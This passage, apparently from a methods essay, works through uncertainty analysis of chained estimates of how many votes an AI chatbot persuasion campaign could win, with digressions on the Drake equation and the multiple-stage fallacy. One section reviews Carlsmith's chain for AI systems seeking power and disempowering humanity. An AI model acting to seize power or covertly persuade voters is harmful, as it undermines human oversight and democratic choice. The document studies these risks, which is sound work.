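Chen and colleagues reached their figure of 57,000 votes by multiplying fixed numbers. The simulation uses distributions for the conversation rate, the lasting effect and the lab-to-field ratio (which Chen and colleagues set to 1). It keeps only the 130 million people who see the advert fixed, because that number describes the imagined campaign rather than a fact about the world.

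| Input | Central value | Distribution | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation rate | 0.88% | Beta, from 73 conversations among 8,253 people | 0.69% to 1.10% |
| Effect after five weeks | 5 points | Normal, standard error 1.5 points | 2.1 to 7.9 points |
| Lab-to-field ratio | 14% | Fitted to the experts' answers | 1% to 60% |

The beta distribution is a standard choice for a share estimated from a count because its values stay between 0 and 1. The 5 points are roughly the average effect on three survey questions, whose standard errors in the paper's appendix are 1.4, 1.6 and 1.6 points. The standard error of an average can't exceed the average of the standard errors, so 1.5 points is, if anything, slightly too large.

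The experts' lowest answer for the ratio is 14 times smaller than their median, but the highest is only 4.3 times larger, so an ordinary lognormal distribution fits badly. One that fits all three numbers starts from a draw z from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

ratio = 0.14 × 14^(z/1.96) if z is negative

ratio = 0.14 × 4.3^(z/1.96) if z is positive

Half the draws are then below 14%, 2.5% are below 1%, and 2.5% are above 60%. But the experts answered a question about a video advert, so applying their answers to a chatbot is an assumption, and it may well be too pessimistic.

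The simulation then goes as follows:

1. Draw a conversation rate, for example 0.95%.
2. Draw a lasting effect, for example 3.8 points.
3. Draw a lab-to-field ratio, for example 6%.
4. Multiply: 130 million × 0.0095 × 0.038 × 0.06 ≈ 2,800 votes.
5. Store the result and go back to step 1, until there are 100,000 results.
6. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and cutting off the lowest 2,500 and the highest 2,500 leaves the 95% interval.

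The simulation's median is about 7,000 votes, its mean is about 10,000, and the interval runs from about 500 to 37,000. The median is a little lower than the 8,000 votes given by multiplying the central values, because the ratio's distribution stretches further down than up.

About one draw in 160 (0.6%) exceeds the published 57,000. That percentage depends on the borrowed ratio, so it isn't the probability that the published figure is too low.

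### Choosing distributions

Data are most useful for choosing a distribution when the chain describes the same setting as the study. A normal distribution suits the lasting effect here because sampling error in a large experiment is close to normal. About one draw in 2,300 is negative, which is too few to matter.

If the campaign concerns a different issue, the distribution also has to cover variation between issues. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the standard deviation of the chatbot's immediate effects on the three issues is about 55% of their average. The five-week effect has a relative sampling error of 30%, and combining the two gives a relative error of around 60%.

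A normal distribution that wide would make about 5% of draws negative, so its shape matters. Negative draws are appropriate if the analyst thinks a chatbot could push people the other way on average, for example by irritating them. An analyst who rules that out could use a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 points, which would widen the interval to roughly 460 to 50,000 votes. Three issues are too few to determine the distribution's width or shape.

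A third source is judgement, the only one available for the lab-to-field ratio. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest thinking about how effects differ between people before guessing the average. For the ratio, an analyst might suppose that 85% of people who start chatting from an advert barely read the replies and keep none of the laboratory effect, 10% keep half of it and 5% keep all of it, which gives an average of 10%. The three percentages are still guesses, but the analyst could check each one with chat transcripts and a follow-up survey, whereas it is hard to say what a direct guess of 10% is based on.

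### How well experts predict persuasion

There is good evidence that experts are poor at predicting which messages will persuade people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment. They then collected 22,763 predictions from 1,524 people who work in politics and 63,442 from members of the public. Both groups did barely better than chance. Practitioners who had long experience or considered themselves experts on the issue did no better than the rest.

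Experts also tend to overestimate effects. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed predictions by 640 behavioural scientists about the results of experiments. The scientists systematically overestimated effects, and simple rules, such as assuming that an intervention has no effect, were at least as accurate. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, and the predictions were correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the effects.

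None of these studies asked anyone to predict how much weaker a video's effect becomes outside a survey. That is a different task from guessing which of two messages works better, and people who have run both survey and field experiments may be fairly good at it. Still, the habit of overestimating is a reason to suspect that 14% is too high for the video. For the chatbot, the same habit suggests that the estimate is too high, but the greater attention people pay in a conversation suggests that it is too low. Nobody has measured either effect.

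The 12 experts each gave one best guess, so the range of 1% to 60% measures how much they disagree rather than how unsure each of them is. Experts who had read the same field experiments could agree closely and all be wrong. If the range covers only 80% of the probability instead of 95%, the simulated interval widens to between about 130 and nearly 80,000 votes.

Asking each expert for a range as well as a best guess lets a simulation include that expert's own uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), one of the more thorough AI risk modeling efforts published so far, presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. For one of these models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence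 intervals, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation for each expert and pooled the results, so the final distribution includes both individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts.

Murray and colleagues found that the experts varied widely in how confident they were. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied far more than estimates of probabilities. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, and the models gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for more capable AI. A narrower range is only an improvement if it contains the truth as often as it should, and nobody can yet check that here. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* proposes a related measure for AI models that could help novices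 in biology. Neither project deals with persuasion, but analysts of persuasion could ask experts for ranges in the same way.

Calibration is easiest to check on questions that already have answers. An analyst could ask the same experts to predict the results of ten completed field experiments and give a 90% range for each. If only five of the ten ranges contain the result, the ranges are too narrow, and the experts' range for the chatbot's ratio should be wider too.

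### Changing one input at a time

The most familiar form of sensitivity analysis moves one input from the bottom of its range to the top while the others stay at their central values. In the campaign example, varying the conversation rate moves the estimate between 6,300 and 10,000 votes, varying the lasting effect moves it between 3,300 and 12,800, and varying the lab-to-field ratio moves it between 570 and 34,000. This method correctly identifies the ratio as the most important input.

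But varying one factor at a time understates the total uncertainty when several factors matter. In the invented chain that ends in 4,000 people, each of the four factors is known to within a factor of 3. Varying them one at a time keeps the estimate between 1,300 and 12,000, but the 95% interval for the product is 440 to 36,000. The true value has about a one in three chance of falling outside the narrower range.

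Varying one input at a time also hides how the inputs interact. Raising the lasting effect from 2.1 to 7.9 points adds about 9,500 votes at a ratio of 14%, about 41,000 at 60%, and fewer than 700 at 1%. An analyst who tested the lasting effect only at a ratio of 14% would see just the first of these results.

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, by Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, uses geometry to show how much an analysis misses when it varies one input at a time. Two uncertain inputs span a square of possible combinations, three span a cube, and more span a higher-dimensional cube. Moving from the centre along one axis at a time never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. Every point reached this way lies inside a ball that just touches the faces of the cube. The ball fills about half the cube with three inputs, but would fill about 16%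 with the five factors of a persuasion chain and only 0.25% with ten inputs.

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 42% failed to explore combinations of inputs properly. They regard the one-at-a-time method as adequate only for linear models, where each input's contribution doesn't depend on the others. Taking logarithms makes a pure product linear, so the method is less misleading here than in a climate model, for example, as long as the analyst reads the results as multiples rather than as numbers of votes.

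### Dividing up the uncertainty

The variances of independent factors' logarithms add up, so each factor has a definite share of the total. In the campaign example, the lab-to-field ratio accounts for about 90% of the log variance, the lasting effect for 9% and the conversation rate for 1%. These figures leave out the few draws in which the effect is negative, because a negative number has no logarithm. They are the right shares to use when uncertainty is expressed as a multiple, as in "7,000, give or take a factor of five or more".

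A reader who cares about the number of votes itself needs a measure on the original scale. The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of one input. For a model with output y and input x,

first-order index = variance of (average y for a given x) / variance of y

Analysts usually estimate this by simulation, but a product of independent factors has an exact formula. Fixing one factor at a given value makes the average product proportional to that value, since the other factors contribute only their means. The numerator is therefore the squared mean of the product times cᵢ², where cᵢ is the factor's relative error. The denominator follows from Goodman's formula, and the squared mean cancels:

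first-order index = cᵢ² / [(1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × … × (1 + cₙ²) − 1]

If the factors are lognormal and sᵢ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of factor i, then cᵢ² = exp(sᵢ²) − 1, so the analyst can calculate every index from the published ranges without running a simulation.

In the campaign example, the relative errors are 96% for the ratio, 30% for the effect and 12% for the rate. The denominator is 1.92 × 1.09 × 1.014 − 1, or about 1.12, so the ratio's index is 0.92 / 1.12, or 82%.

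| Input | Votes when only this input changes | Share of log variance | First-order Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation rate | 6,300 to 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Effect after five weeks | 3,300 to 12,800 | 9% | 8% |
| Lab-to-field ratio | 570 to 34,000 | 90% | 82% |
| Combinations of inputs | not explored | none | 9% |

The first-order indices add up to only 91%. The last row shows the other 9% of the variance, which comes from interactions, such as draws in which the effect and the ratio are both high. Interactions grow quickly when several factors are very uncertain. In the invented chain, each of the four factors has 25% of the log variance but a first-order index of only 15%, and interactions account for 41% of the variance. An analyst who looked only at the first-order indices could conclude that no factor matters much.

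By both measures, a larger survey would barely reduce the uncertainty. With no sampling error in the lasting effect, the interval would still run from about 570 to 35,000 votes. If the researchers instead knew that the ratio was exactly 14%, it would run from about 3,200 to 13,400. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 4, compared with more than 70 in the full simulation.

The ratio cannot be known exactly, but even a rough measurement would help a great deal. Knowing it to within a factor of 2 would reduce the uncertainty in the whole chain to a factor of about 2.5.

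### What to measure next

Sensitivity analysis identifies the input that contributes the most uncertainty, which Saltelli and colleagues call factor prioritisation. It doesn't show whether reducing that uncertainty is worth the money, because that depends on whether the new information could change a decision. The risk-governance organisation IRGC (2018) lists decisions about acquiring more information among the cases that call for explicit uncertainty analysis.

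Suppose a $2 million safeguard would stop the chatbot campaign completely, and a regulator is willing to spend $100 for each vote it prevents the campaign from winning. The safeguard is worth buying if the campaign would win more than 20,000 votes. The simulated mean is 10,000 votes, which would be worth $1 million to prevent, so the regulator should decline.

In about 12% of the draws, though, the campaign wins more than 20,000 votes and declining is a mistake. A regulator who knew the truth would buy the safeguard in exactly those cases. The gain is

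value of perfect information = average of the best net benefit in each draw − best net benefit on average

The regulator's best option on average is to decline, which has a net benefit of zero. With perfect information, the regulator would decline except in draws above 20,000 votes, where the net benefit is $100 for each vote over that number. The average net benefit over all draws would then be about $140,000, which is the most that a study informing only this decision could be worth.

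Repeating the calculation for one input at a time shows which is most worth studying. Learning the exact lab-to-field ratio would be worth about $110,000, and learning the exact five-week effect about $30. The five-week effect is worth so little to learn because, at the average ratio, it would have to be at least twice the estimate to justify the safeguard, and sampling error almost never produces a gap that large. A bigger follow-up survey would therefore make the published estimate more precise but would rarely change this regulator's decision.

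Measuring the ratio is expensive, however. One design would recruit people through real adverts and randomly assign them a persuasive or neutral chatbot. The regulator's threshold corresponds to a lasting effect of about 1.7 points in ordinary life, while a ratio of 14% implies 0.7 points. Telling these apart would take a standard error of around 0.5 points. Chen and colleagues' follow-up compared about 2,600 people and had a standard error of 1.6 points on the tuition question, so the trial would need roughly ten times as many. At $3.68 per conversation, recruiting 26,000 people would cost about $96,000 before any follow-up survey.

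The trial would barely pay for itself, if at all, because it would cost nearly as much as perfect information is worth and provide only imperfect information. The case for it is much stronger if dozens of regulators and companies face similar decisions and can share the result. The dollar amounts are invented, but the ranking of the inputs depends only on the number of votes at which the decision changes, not on the dollar value of a vote.

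### What more draws cannot fix

Running more draws reduces only the randomness that the simulation itself adds. With 100,000 draws, the upper end of the campaign's interval is already accurate to about 1%. Ten million draws would make the upper end more accurate, but the interval would stay as wide because its width comes from the analyst's input distributions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* accepts the technique on condition that it has "adequate supporting data and credible assumptions".

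Analysts who want to appear neutral often give an unknown quantity a uniform distribution, which makes every value in a range equally likely. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) argues that this assumes more than the analyst knows. He asked members of a risk-analysis mailing list to multiply a number between 0.2 and 0.4 by a number between 0.3 and 0.5, and gave them no other information. About two thirds of the 55 who replied gave the range 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, usually a Monte Carlo simulation with uniform distributions.

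That simulation makes results near the ends of the range very unlikely. Values above 0.18 make up one seventh of the range but only 2.6% of the draws. Nothing in the question justifies treating results near the ends as so unlikely. If the true numbers are 0.4 and 0.5, the product is always 0.2.

The same habit would seriously distort estimates from a persuasion chain. The table uses three distributions for the lab-to-field ratio, each almost entirely between 1% and 60%, and keeps the other inputs fixed at their published values.

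| Distribution of the ratio | Median votes | Chance of more than 20,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the experts' median and range | 8,000 | 11% |
| Uniform from 1% to 60% | 17,500 | 43% |
| Uniform on a log scale from 1% to 60% | 4,500 | 13% |

The medians of the two uniform versions differ by a factor of four. Someone who knows only the range has no reason to prefer either version, since the choice depends on whether values between 1% and 2% should get as much total probability as values between 30% and 60%. The ordinary uniform version also puts the ratio above 14% in nearly four out of five draws, although the experts' median estimate was 14%.

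Assuming that inputs are independent is also a claim about how they relate. Ferson gives an example with two lognormal quantities whose product exceeds a danger level 6.5% of the time if they are independent. If the analyst knows nothing about how they depend on each other, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. Trying different correlations, as in the earlier table for the invented chain, explores only part of this range, because two quantities with the same correlation can still be linked in many ways, for example only at their extremes.

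### Two-level simulation and probability bounds

Part of the spread in a simulation may be real variation rather than ignorance. Some campaigns have better adverts than others, for example, and more research would not change that. A two-level simulation separates these two sources of spread. An outer loop draws values for the unknown quantities, such as the typical lab-to-field ratio. For each draw, an inner loop simulates many campaigns that differ from one another. This produces a separate distribution of results for each outer draw.

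Suppose the typical ratio lies between 5% and 30%, and individual campaigns fall within a factor of 3 of it. Fewer than one campaign in a thousand wins more than 20,000 votes if the typical ratio is 5%, but about 40% do if it is 30%. A one-level simulation that drew the typical ratio and each campaign's deviation from it together, with the typical ratio uniform on a log scale, would give a single figure of 9%. A regulator could easily read that as "one campaign in eleven", even though the true share depends on the typical ratio and could be anywhere from almost zero to about 40%.

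Two-level simulation still needs a distribution for its outer loop. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) therefore object in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* that it often relies on assumptions the analyst can't justify. The choice of method also changes the answer. In *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, Simon (1999) applied four probabilistic methods to data from one polluted site in the United States, and the estimates of high-end risk ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0033, a sixteenfold difference.

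Probability bounds analysis drops the unjustified assumptions and works out every answer that remains possible. If the analyst knows only ranges, this is interval arithmetic. Multiplying the low ends of the three 95% ranges in the campaign example gives about 190 votes, and multiplying the high ends gives 68,000. Each range has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 15%, however the errors depend on one another. If the three ranges are sound, there is at least an 85% chance that the true number of votes lies between 190 and 68,000.

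This guarantee comes with a wider interval and a lower stated probability. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of more than 350, about five times the simulation's factor. Interval arithmetic also doesn't show whether 30,000 votes is more or less likely than 3,000.

The bounds narrow as the analyst adds knowledge, and the method can combine a full distribution for one input with much vaguer information about another. Suppose the regulator accepts the distributions for the conversation rate and the lasting effect but knows only that the ratio is between 1% and 60%. The probability that the campaign wins more than 20,000 votes could then be anything from practically 0, if the ratio is 1%, to 91%, if it is 60%.

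Adding the experts' median gives the ratio an even chance of being above or below 14%. A ratio below 14% practically never produces 20,000 votes. In the worst case, every ratio above 14% is 60%, which produces 20,000 votes 91% of the time, so the upper bound on the probability is half of that, or about 45%. The bound rises to 50% if the ratio might also depend on the other inputs. The full simulation gives 12%, which is lower mostly because of the shape of the curve drawn between the experts' median and their highest answer. Chen and colleagues published a chart of all 12 answers, which could narrow the bounds further, but only a field measurement of the ratio would test whether the experts are right.

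## The Drake equation and the case against chained estimates

The quarrel over whether to multiply uncertain factors at all is much older than AI persuasion, and most of it concerns alien life. In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals humans could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the share of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. fl is the share of habitable planets where life appears, fi is the share of planets with life where intelligence evolves, and fc is the share of intelligent species that send detectable signals. L is the number of years a civilisation keeps signalling. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that the result is an average over a long period,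 not a count at any one moment.

Astronomers can observe stars and planets, so they know the early factors fairly well. The later ones are mostly guesswork, because Earth is the only planet known to have life. Drake simplified the equation to N = L, which holds if the factors before L multiply to about one new civilisation a year. If civilisations last 10,000 years, the galaxy contains about 10,000 of them. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between estimates like this and the fact that nobody has detected another civilisation.

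### An average of 100 and an empty galaxy

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using point estimates. They start with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has intelligent life. If each factor is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars has on average 100 stars with intelligent life. The chance that it has none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so finding it empty would be astonishing.

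Now suppose nobody knows the nine factors, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average of each is still 0.1, and the average number of stars with life is still 100. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random many times, the galaxy had no stars with life in 21% of the draws.

This happens because a factor in this example can be at most twice its central value but can easily be a tenth of it or less. A single high factor therefore cannot offset a very low one. The median draw gives an expected number of only about 9 stars with life. Fewer than one draw in five gives more than 100, but a few of these give thousands, which raises the average.

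Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with published estimates for the Drake equation, repeatedly picking one value at random for each factor and multiplying the picks. The median was 100 civilisations, yet humanity was alone in the galaxy in about 30% of the results. When they used their own distributions instead, the chance that humanity is alone rose to 52%, even though the mean was about 27 million civilisations. Given these figures, our failure to detect other civilisations is not very surprising.

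The same thing can happen in a persuasion chain, though it is much less likely. The equivalent of an empty galaxy is a campaign that moves practically nobody. In the invented example with a median of 4,000 people, the analyst knew four factors to within a factor of 3, which leaves a 2% chance that the true number is below 400. If the analyst knew each only to within a factor of 10, the chance would be 16%, but the point estimate would still be 4,000.

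### Invented inputs

One objection is that an invented distribution is no better than an invented number but looks more scientific. In the toy case, the result depends heavily on the ranges chosen. If each factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 instead of 0 to 0.2, the averages would stay the same, but the galaxy would be empty well under 1% of the time.

The full model depends similarly on the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate at which life appears a range of well over fifty orders of magnitude (powers of ten). If life instead appeared on every habitable planet and their other ranges stayed the same, the chance of an empty galaxy would fall from 52% to about 10%. The chance of an empty observable universe would fall from 38% to zero, because even the lowest possible draw for one galaxy gives plenty of civilisations when multiplied by a hundred billion galaxies.

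In *The Drake Equation at 60*, Gertz (2021) argues for abandoning the equation. Attempts to solve it have produced answers that span eight orders of magnitude, and only observation can settle the unknown factors. He adds that a solution would make no practical difference, because astronomers would still have to search the sky target by target. He grants that the equation was extremely useful in starting the search, but thinks it now mostly hinders new thinking.

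*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* concedes that nobody can supply accurate inputs to the Drake equation but argues that it still has quantitative uses. One familiar argument is that a product of many independent factors is roughly lognormal. But that determines only the distribution's shape, and the dispute is about its centre and width.

A better reply is that Sandberg and colleagues are disputing a confident claim, that the galaxy ought to be full of life, so they only have to show that very low values are consistent with what anyone knows. The 52% is invented in the sense critics mean. But many other made-up inputs, though not all, would also lead to the conclusion that the chance isn't negligible. Made-up ranges can show that someone else is overconfident, but they can't support a best estimate.

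Chained estimates of persuasion are easier to test than the Drake equation because researchers can repeat campaigns and measure them. The main guess in Chen and colleagues' chain is the lab-to-field ratio, and even the experts' answers for the video span less than two orders of magnitude. The objection to chained estimates applies fully to that ratio, which is a reason to run the missing experiment.

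When an input is unknown, an analyst can also leave it open. Lares, Funes and Gramajo (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations*, consider the biological factors in the Drake equation too uncertain for planning searches, so they make no assumptions about how life begins. Their simulation has three settings: the average time between the appearance of one civilisation and the next, the average lifetime of a civilisation, and the greatest distance at which a signal is detectable. They report results for many combinations of these settings. Contact is unlikely in most of them, and it depends more on how long civilisations last than on how many there are. The equivalent for persuasion is the earlier table, which shows votes at different lab-to-field ratios without indicating which ratio is right.

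### Published guesses

Published guesses are not independent measurements, so drawing from the literature does not fully avoid the problem of invented ranges. Researchers read one another and repeat the same figures. People who doubt that aliens exist seldom publish a value for each factor, so the collection leans towards optimism, as Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge. It also has flaws that bias it towards pessimism. One of the lowest values comes from a 1980 argument by the physicist Frank Tipler that rests on the absence of alien probes, which is what the calculation is meant to explain.

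The exercise can be defended as a test of whether researchers' opinions are consistent. If even a collection of estimates that leans towards optimism leaves a 30% chance that we are alone, the researchers who published those estimates should not have been so surprised by the silence. This holds even if their opinions are worthless as evidence about the galaxy.

Taking each factor from a different author creates another problem, because it separates estimates that belong together. Suppose one analyst thinks that 10% of people will be exposed to AI persuasion, that it works as well in ordinary life as in the laboratory, and that half the effect lasts. Another thinks that 1% will be exposed, that it works a tenth as well, and that a twentieth of the effect lasts. The products of their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. If the two analysts are equally likely to be right, the appropriate mean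 is the average of the two products. Choosing each factor at random from either analyst gives a mean only a third as high, because most of the resulting chains mix one analyst's high estimates with the other's low ones.

Anyone who surveys experts about a persuasion chain should therefore multiply each expert's answers together and then combine the products, unless there is good reason to think the experts' errors on different factors are unrelated.

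### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to one in 64. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chances at 75%, according to the encyclopedia entry *multiple stage fallacy*. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied 25%.

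Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made this his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who break an event into stages tend to underestimate its probability. Each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, but few people adjust enough for this. For example, if Trump won the early primaries, that would mean he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought. People also overlook routes to the same outcome that skip some of the listed stages. And because they avoid giving any stage an extreme probability, anyone who wants a small answer can get one by adding stages.

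Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them far less likely. He admitted that it's hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to update fully each time. His first version also had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected.

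Kaufman argues more broadly that two examples don't show whether the method usually helps or hurts. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people who see an advert will buy by multiplying the rates for each step. In his view these estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate directly. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's statement, a participant recalls that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Neither these examples nor Silver's mistake is systematic evidence. A 2% forecast that goes wrong once proves little. The 25% chance that his stages implied after Trump had won four of them is a more telling failure.

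The first part of a persuasion chain is the kind of calculation Kaufman has in mind. Of the accounts that Chen and colleagues' first Meta advert reached, 4.5% clicked, and 8.5% of those who clicked typed something to the chatbot. Multiplying these rates gives 0.38% of the accounts reached. The researchers measured the second rate among people who had already clicked, so nobody had to imagine it.

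Yudkowsky's warning applies better to the later factors. A person who has clicked on a political advert and started typing is unusually interested, so the lab-to-field ratio should be the one for that kind of person. An analyst who uses the experts' 14% for the video has probably not adjusted for the click. The measured effect may also already include some of the losses from distrust, distraction and novelty wearing off, so a separate discount for each could count the same loss twice. Even if a discount of one half seems reasonable for each, the three together cut the estimate to an eighth.

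One way to check a chained estimate is to start with all the voters who change sides and estimate AI's share. Suppose 5% of voters change sides during a campaign for any reason, and AI causes 1% of those changes. That gives 0.05 percentage points, close to the 0.04 points from the original invented chain. If the two estimates differed by a factor of 50, at least one would contain a serious mistake.

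### Carlsmith's chain for AI risk

The same dispute has run for several years over a chain with much higher stakes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His six premises include that sufficiently capable systems will be feasible to build, that making them safe will be difficult, that they will disempower nearly everyone, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. He originally multiplied his probabilities for the premises to get about 5%, and later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He acknowledges that adding premises may push the result down, but he also calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of them are false.

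Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks this concession is too small. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own estimates show the effect, at 77% for a three-step version of the argument and 69% for the six-step version. He considered both too low.

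Carlsmith replies that some claims do require several things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning. The skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and making anything that links the steps a separate premise. He also doubts that other routes to catastrophe account for much of the probability. Soares would prefer a second chain for the opposite outcome, listing everything humanity needs to survive. That is useful, but as Carlsmith notes, the result depends mainly on whether survival requires every item on the list.

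In the 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, also posted under the name Froolow, Bates applied the method of Sandberg and colleagues to Carlsmith's chain. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying a typical answer for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Bates then built 5,000 chains by picking each step's probability from a random respondent. Just over half gave a chance below 3%, and the headline estimate was 1.6%.

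Nearly all of the difference between 18.7% and 1.6% comes from the choice of averages, not from accounting for uncertainty. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives a lot of weight to very low values. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results is about 9.7%. Multiplying the ordinary means of the survey answers also gives 9.7% without any simulation, as expected for independent factors. The 18.7% was higher because Bates had summarised the answers for each step with a geometric mean of odds.

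Critics of the essay objected that the ordinary mean is the right one for a single event. If a catastrophe is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of happening, a bettor should treat the chance as 25%, not the 9% given by the geometric mean of the odds. On this view, the spread that matters so much for the number of civilisations doesn't matter when the chain's result is itself a probability.

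They also questioned the shuffling, since respondents who were pessimistic about one step might be pessimistic about the others. Bates checked this by multiplying each respondent's own answers together, and the ordinary mean rose from 9.7% to 17.3%, although missing answers may explain part of the difference. Bates considers the summary figure less important than the distribution, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies, and funders should therefore pay for research to find out which one they are in. That argument depends on research being able to tell the two worlds apart, and it is weak if the spread reflects only disagreement among 42 people.

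A chained estimate of persuasion usually ends in a number of votes, so its spread is informative, as is the spread in the Drake equation's estimate of the number of civilisations. But if the question is whether AI will change who wins a particular election, the answer is a single probability, so the analyst should average over the draws.

### Routes that the chain leaves out

The Drake equation counts civilisations where they arise. *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019) notes that it ignores their spread between stars, which could fill a galaxy even if life began only once. Better values for the seven factors would not fix this omission. Persuasion can also spread, and the basic chain has no term for that spread.

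If each point of opinion change among chatbot users leads to m points among their friends, who influence their own friends at the same rate, the total change is 1 / (1 − m) times the direct effect. The total is a quarter larger than the direct effect when m is 0.2, and twice as large when m is 0.5. Multiplying the invented estimate of 4,000 by either factor would keep it well inside its range of 440 to 36,000. Talk between people would overwhelm the other errors only if m were close to 1. The value of m could also be negative, if friends mostly argue back.

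Repeated contact could matter more. The chain counts each exposed person once and gives them the effect of one conversation. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation every week, and each effect halves every 25 days. About 82% of an effect remains a week later, so the effects build up to

1 / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 5.7

times that of a single conversation. This is close to a ceiling for that rate of fading, because the fourth conversation on a subject probably moves people less than the first.

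Influence on what people discuss is harder to include in a chained estimate. In an invented example, 30% of voters prefer one party on immigration and the other on health care. If many AI-written posts make immigration the main topic, and one in twenty of these voters switches party as a result, 1.5% of all votes move. No one has changed their opinion on either issue, so the estimated impact would be zero in a chain based on opinion change. The posts could also affect people who never saw them, through news coverage of the argument. This kind of influence needs a separate estimate that starts from what voters consider important.

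Adding routes can inflate an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage...* describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which someone lists many alternative ways for an event to happen, gives each a modest probability and ends up with a large total. Ten unmeasured routes at 0.02 points each would raise an estimate from 0.04 points to 0.24. The routes may also overlap, since a friend's argument and a news report can reach the same voter.

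A persuasion chain that leaves out some routes of influence can overestimate the total shift, so an analyst can't treat it as a lower bound either. Some of the missing routes work against the campaign, including disagreement from friends, counterarguments from rival chatbots and voters' resentment at being targeted. Carlsmith can treat his estimate as a lower bound because additional routes to catastrophe can only raise its probability.

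### When a chain is worth writing down

A chain of estimates can set an upper limit even when it can't give a good estimate. By Chen and colleagues' count, an advert shown to 130 million Americans would start about 1.15 million conversations. If each conversation had the largest effect they measured on any issue, 20.3 points, and that effect neither faded nor shrank outside the laboratory, the campaign would win about 230,000 supporters, or 0.09% of adults. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the lab-to-field ratio, only the assumption that it is at most 1. Anyone who believes that such a campaign would shift national opinion by five points has to identify another way the campaign would do so, or explain why 50 times as many people would respond.

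Chained estimates are also useful for comparing options that share their most uncertain factors. If a campaign can send the same recruits to either of two chatbots, the response rate cancels out of the comparison, and the lab-to-field ratio probably comes close to cancelling. The comparison then depends mainly on the difference between the chatbots' effects, which an experiment can measure.

A chained estimate is hardest to defend when one factor is a guess and the answer depends almost entirely on it. It is then more honest to leave that factor blank in the formula and give the value at which the decision would change. The regulator would buy a safeguard against a campaign that wins more than 20,000 votes, which would require a lab-to-field ratio above about 35%. People can debate whether a ratio that high is plausible without first agreeing on a probability distribution for it.

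## Field experiments that measure the whole chain

A field experiment can bypass most of the chain. Researchers give some people a persuasive system to use in ordinary life, leave others alone, and compare the two groups' opinions at the end. The difference reflects how many people received the content, how much it moved them and how much of that effect had faded. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran such an experiment in the summer of 2026 and described it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They also ran a conventional survey experiment on some of the participants, so their data can be used to compare the estimate from multiplying the steps in the chain directly with the measured effect.

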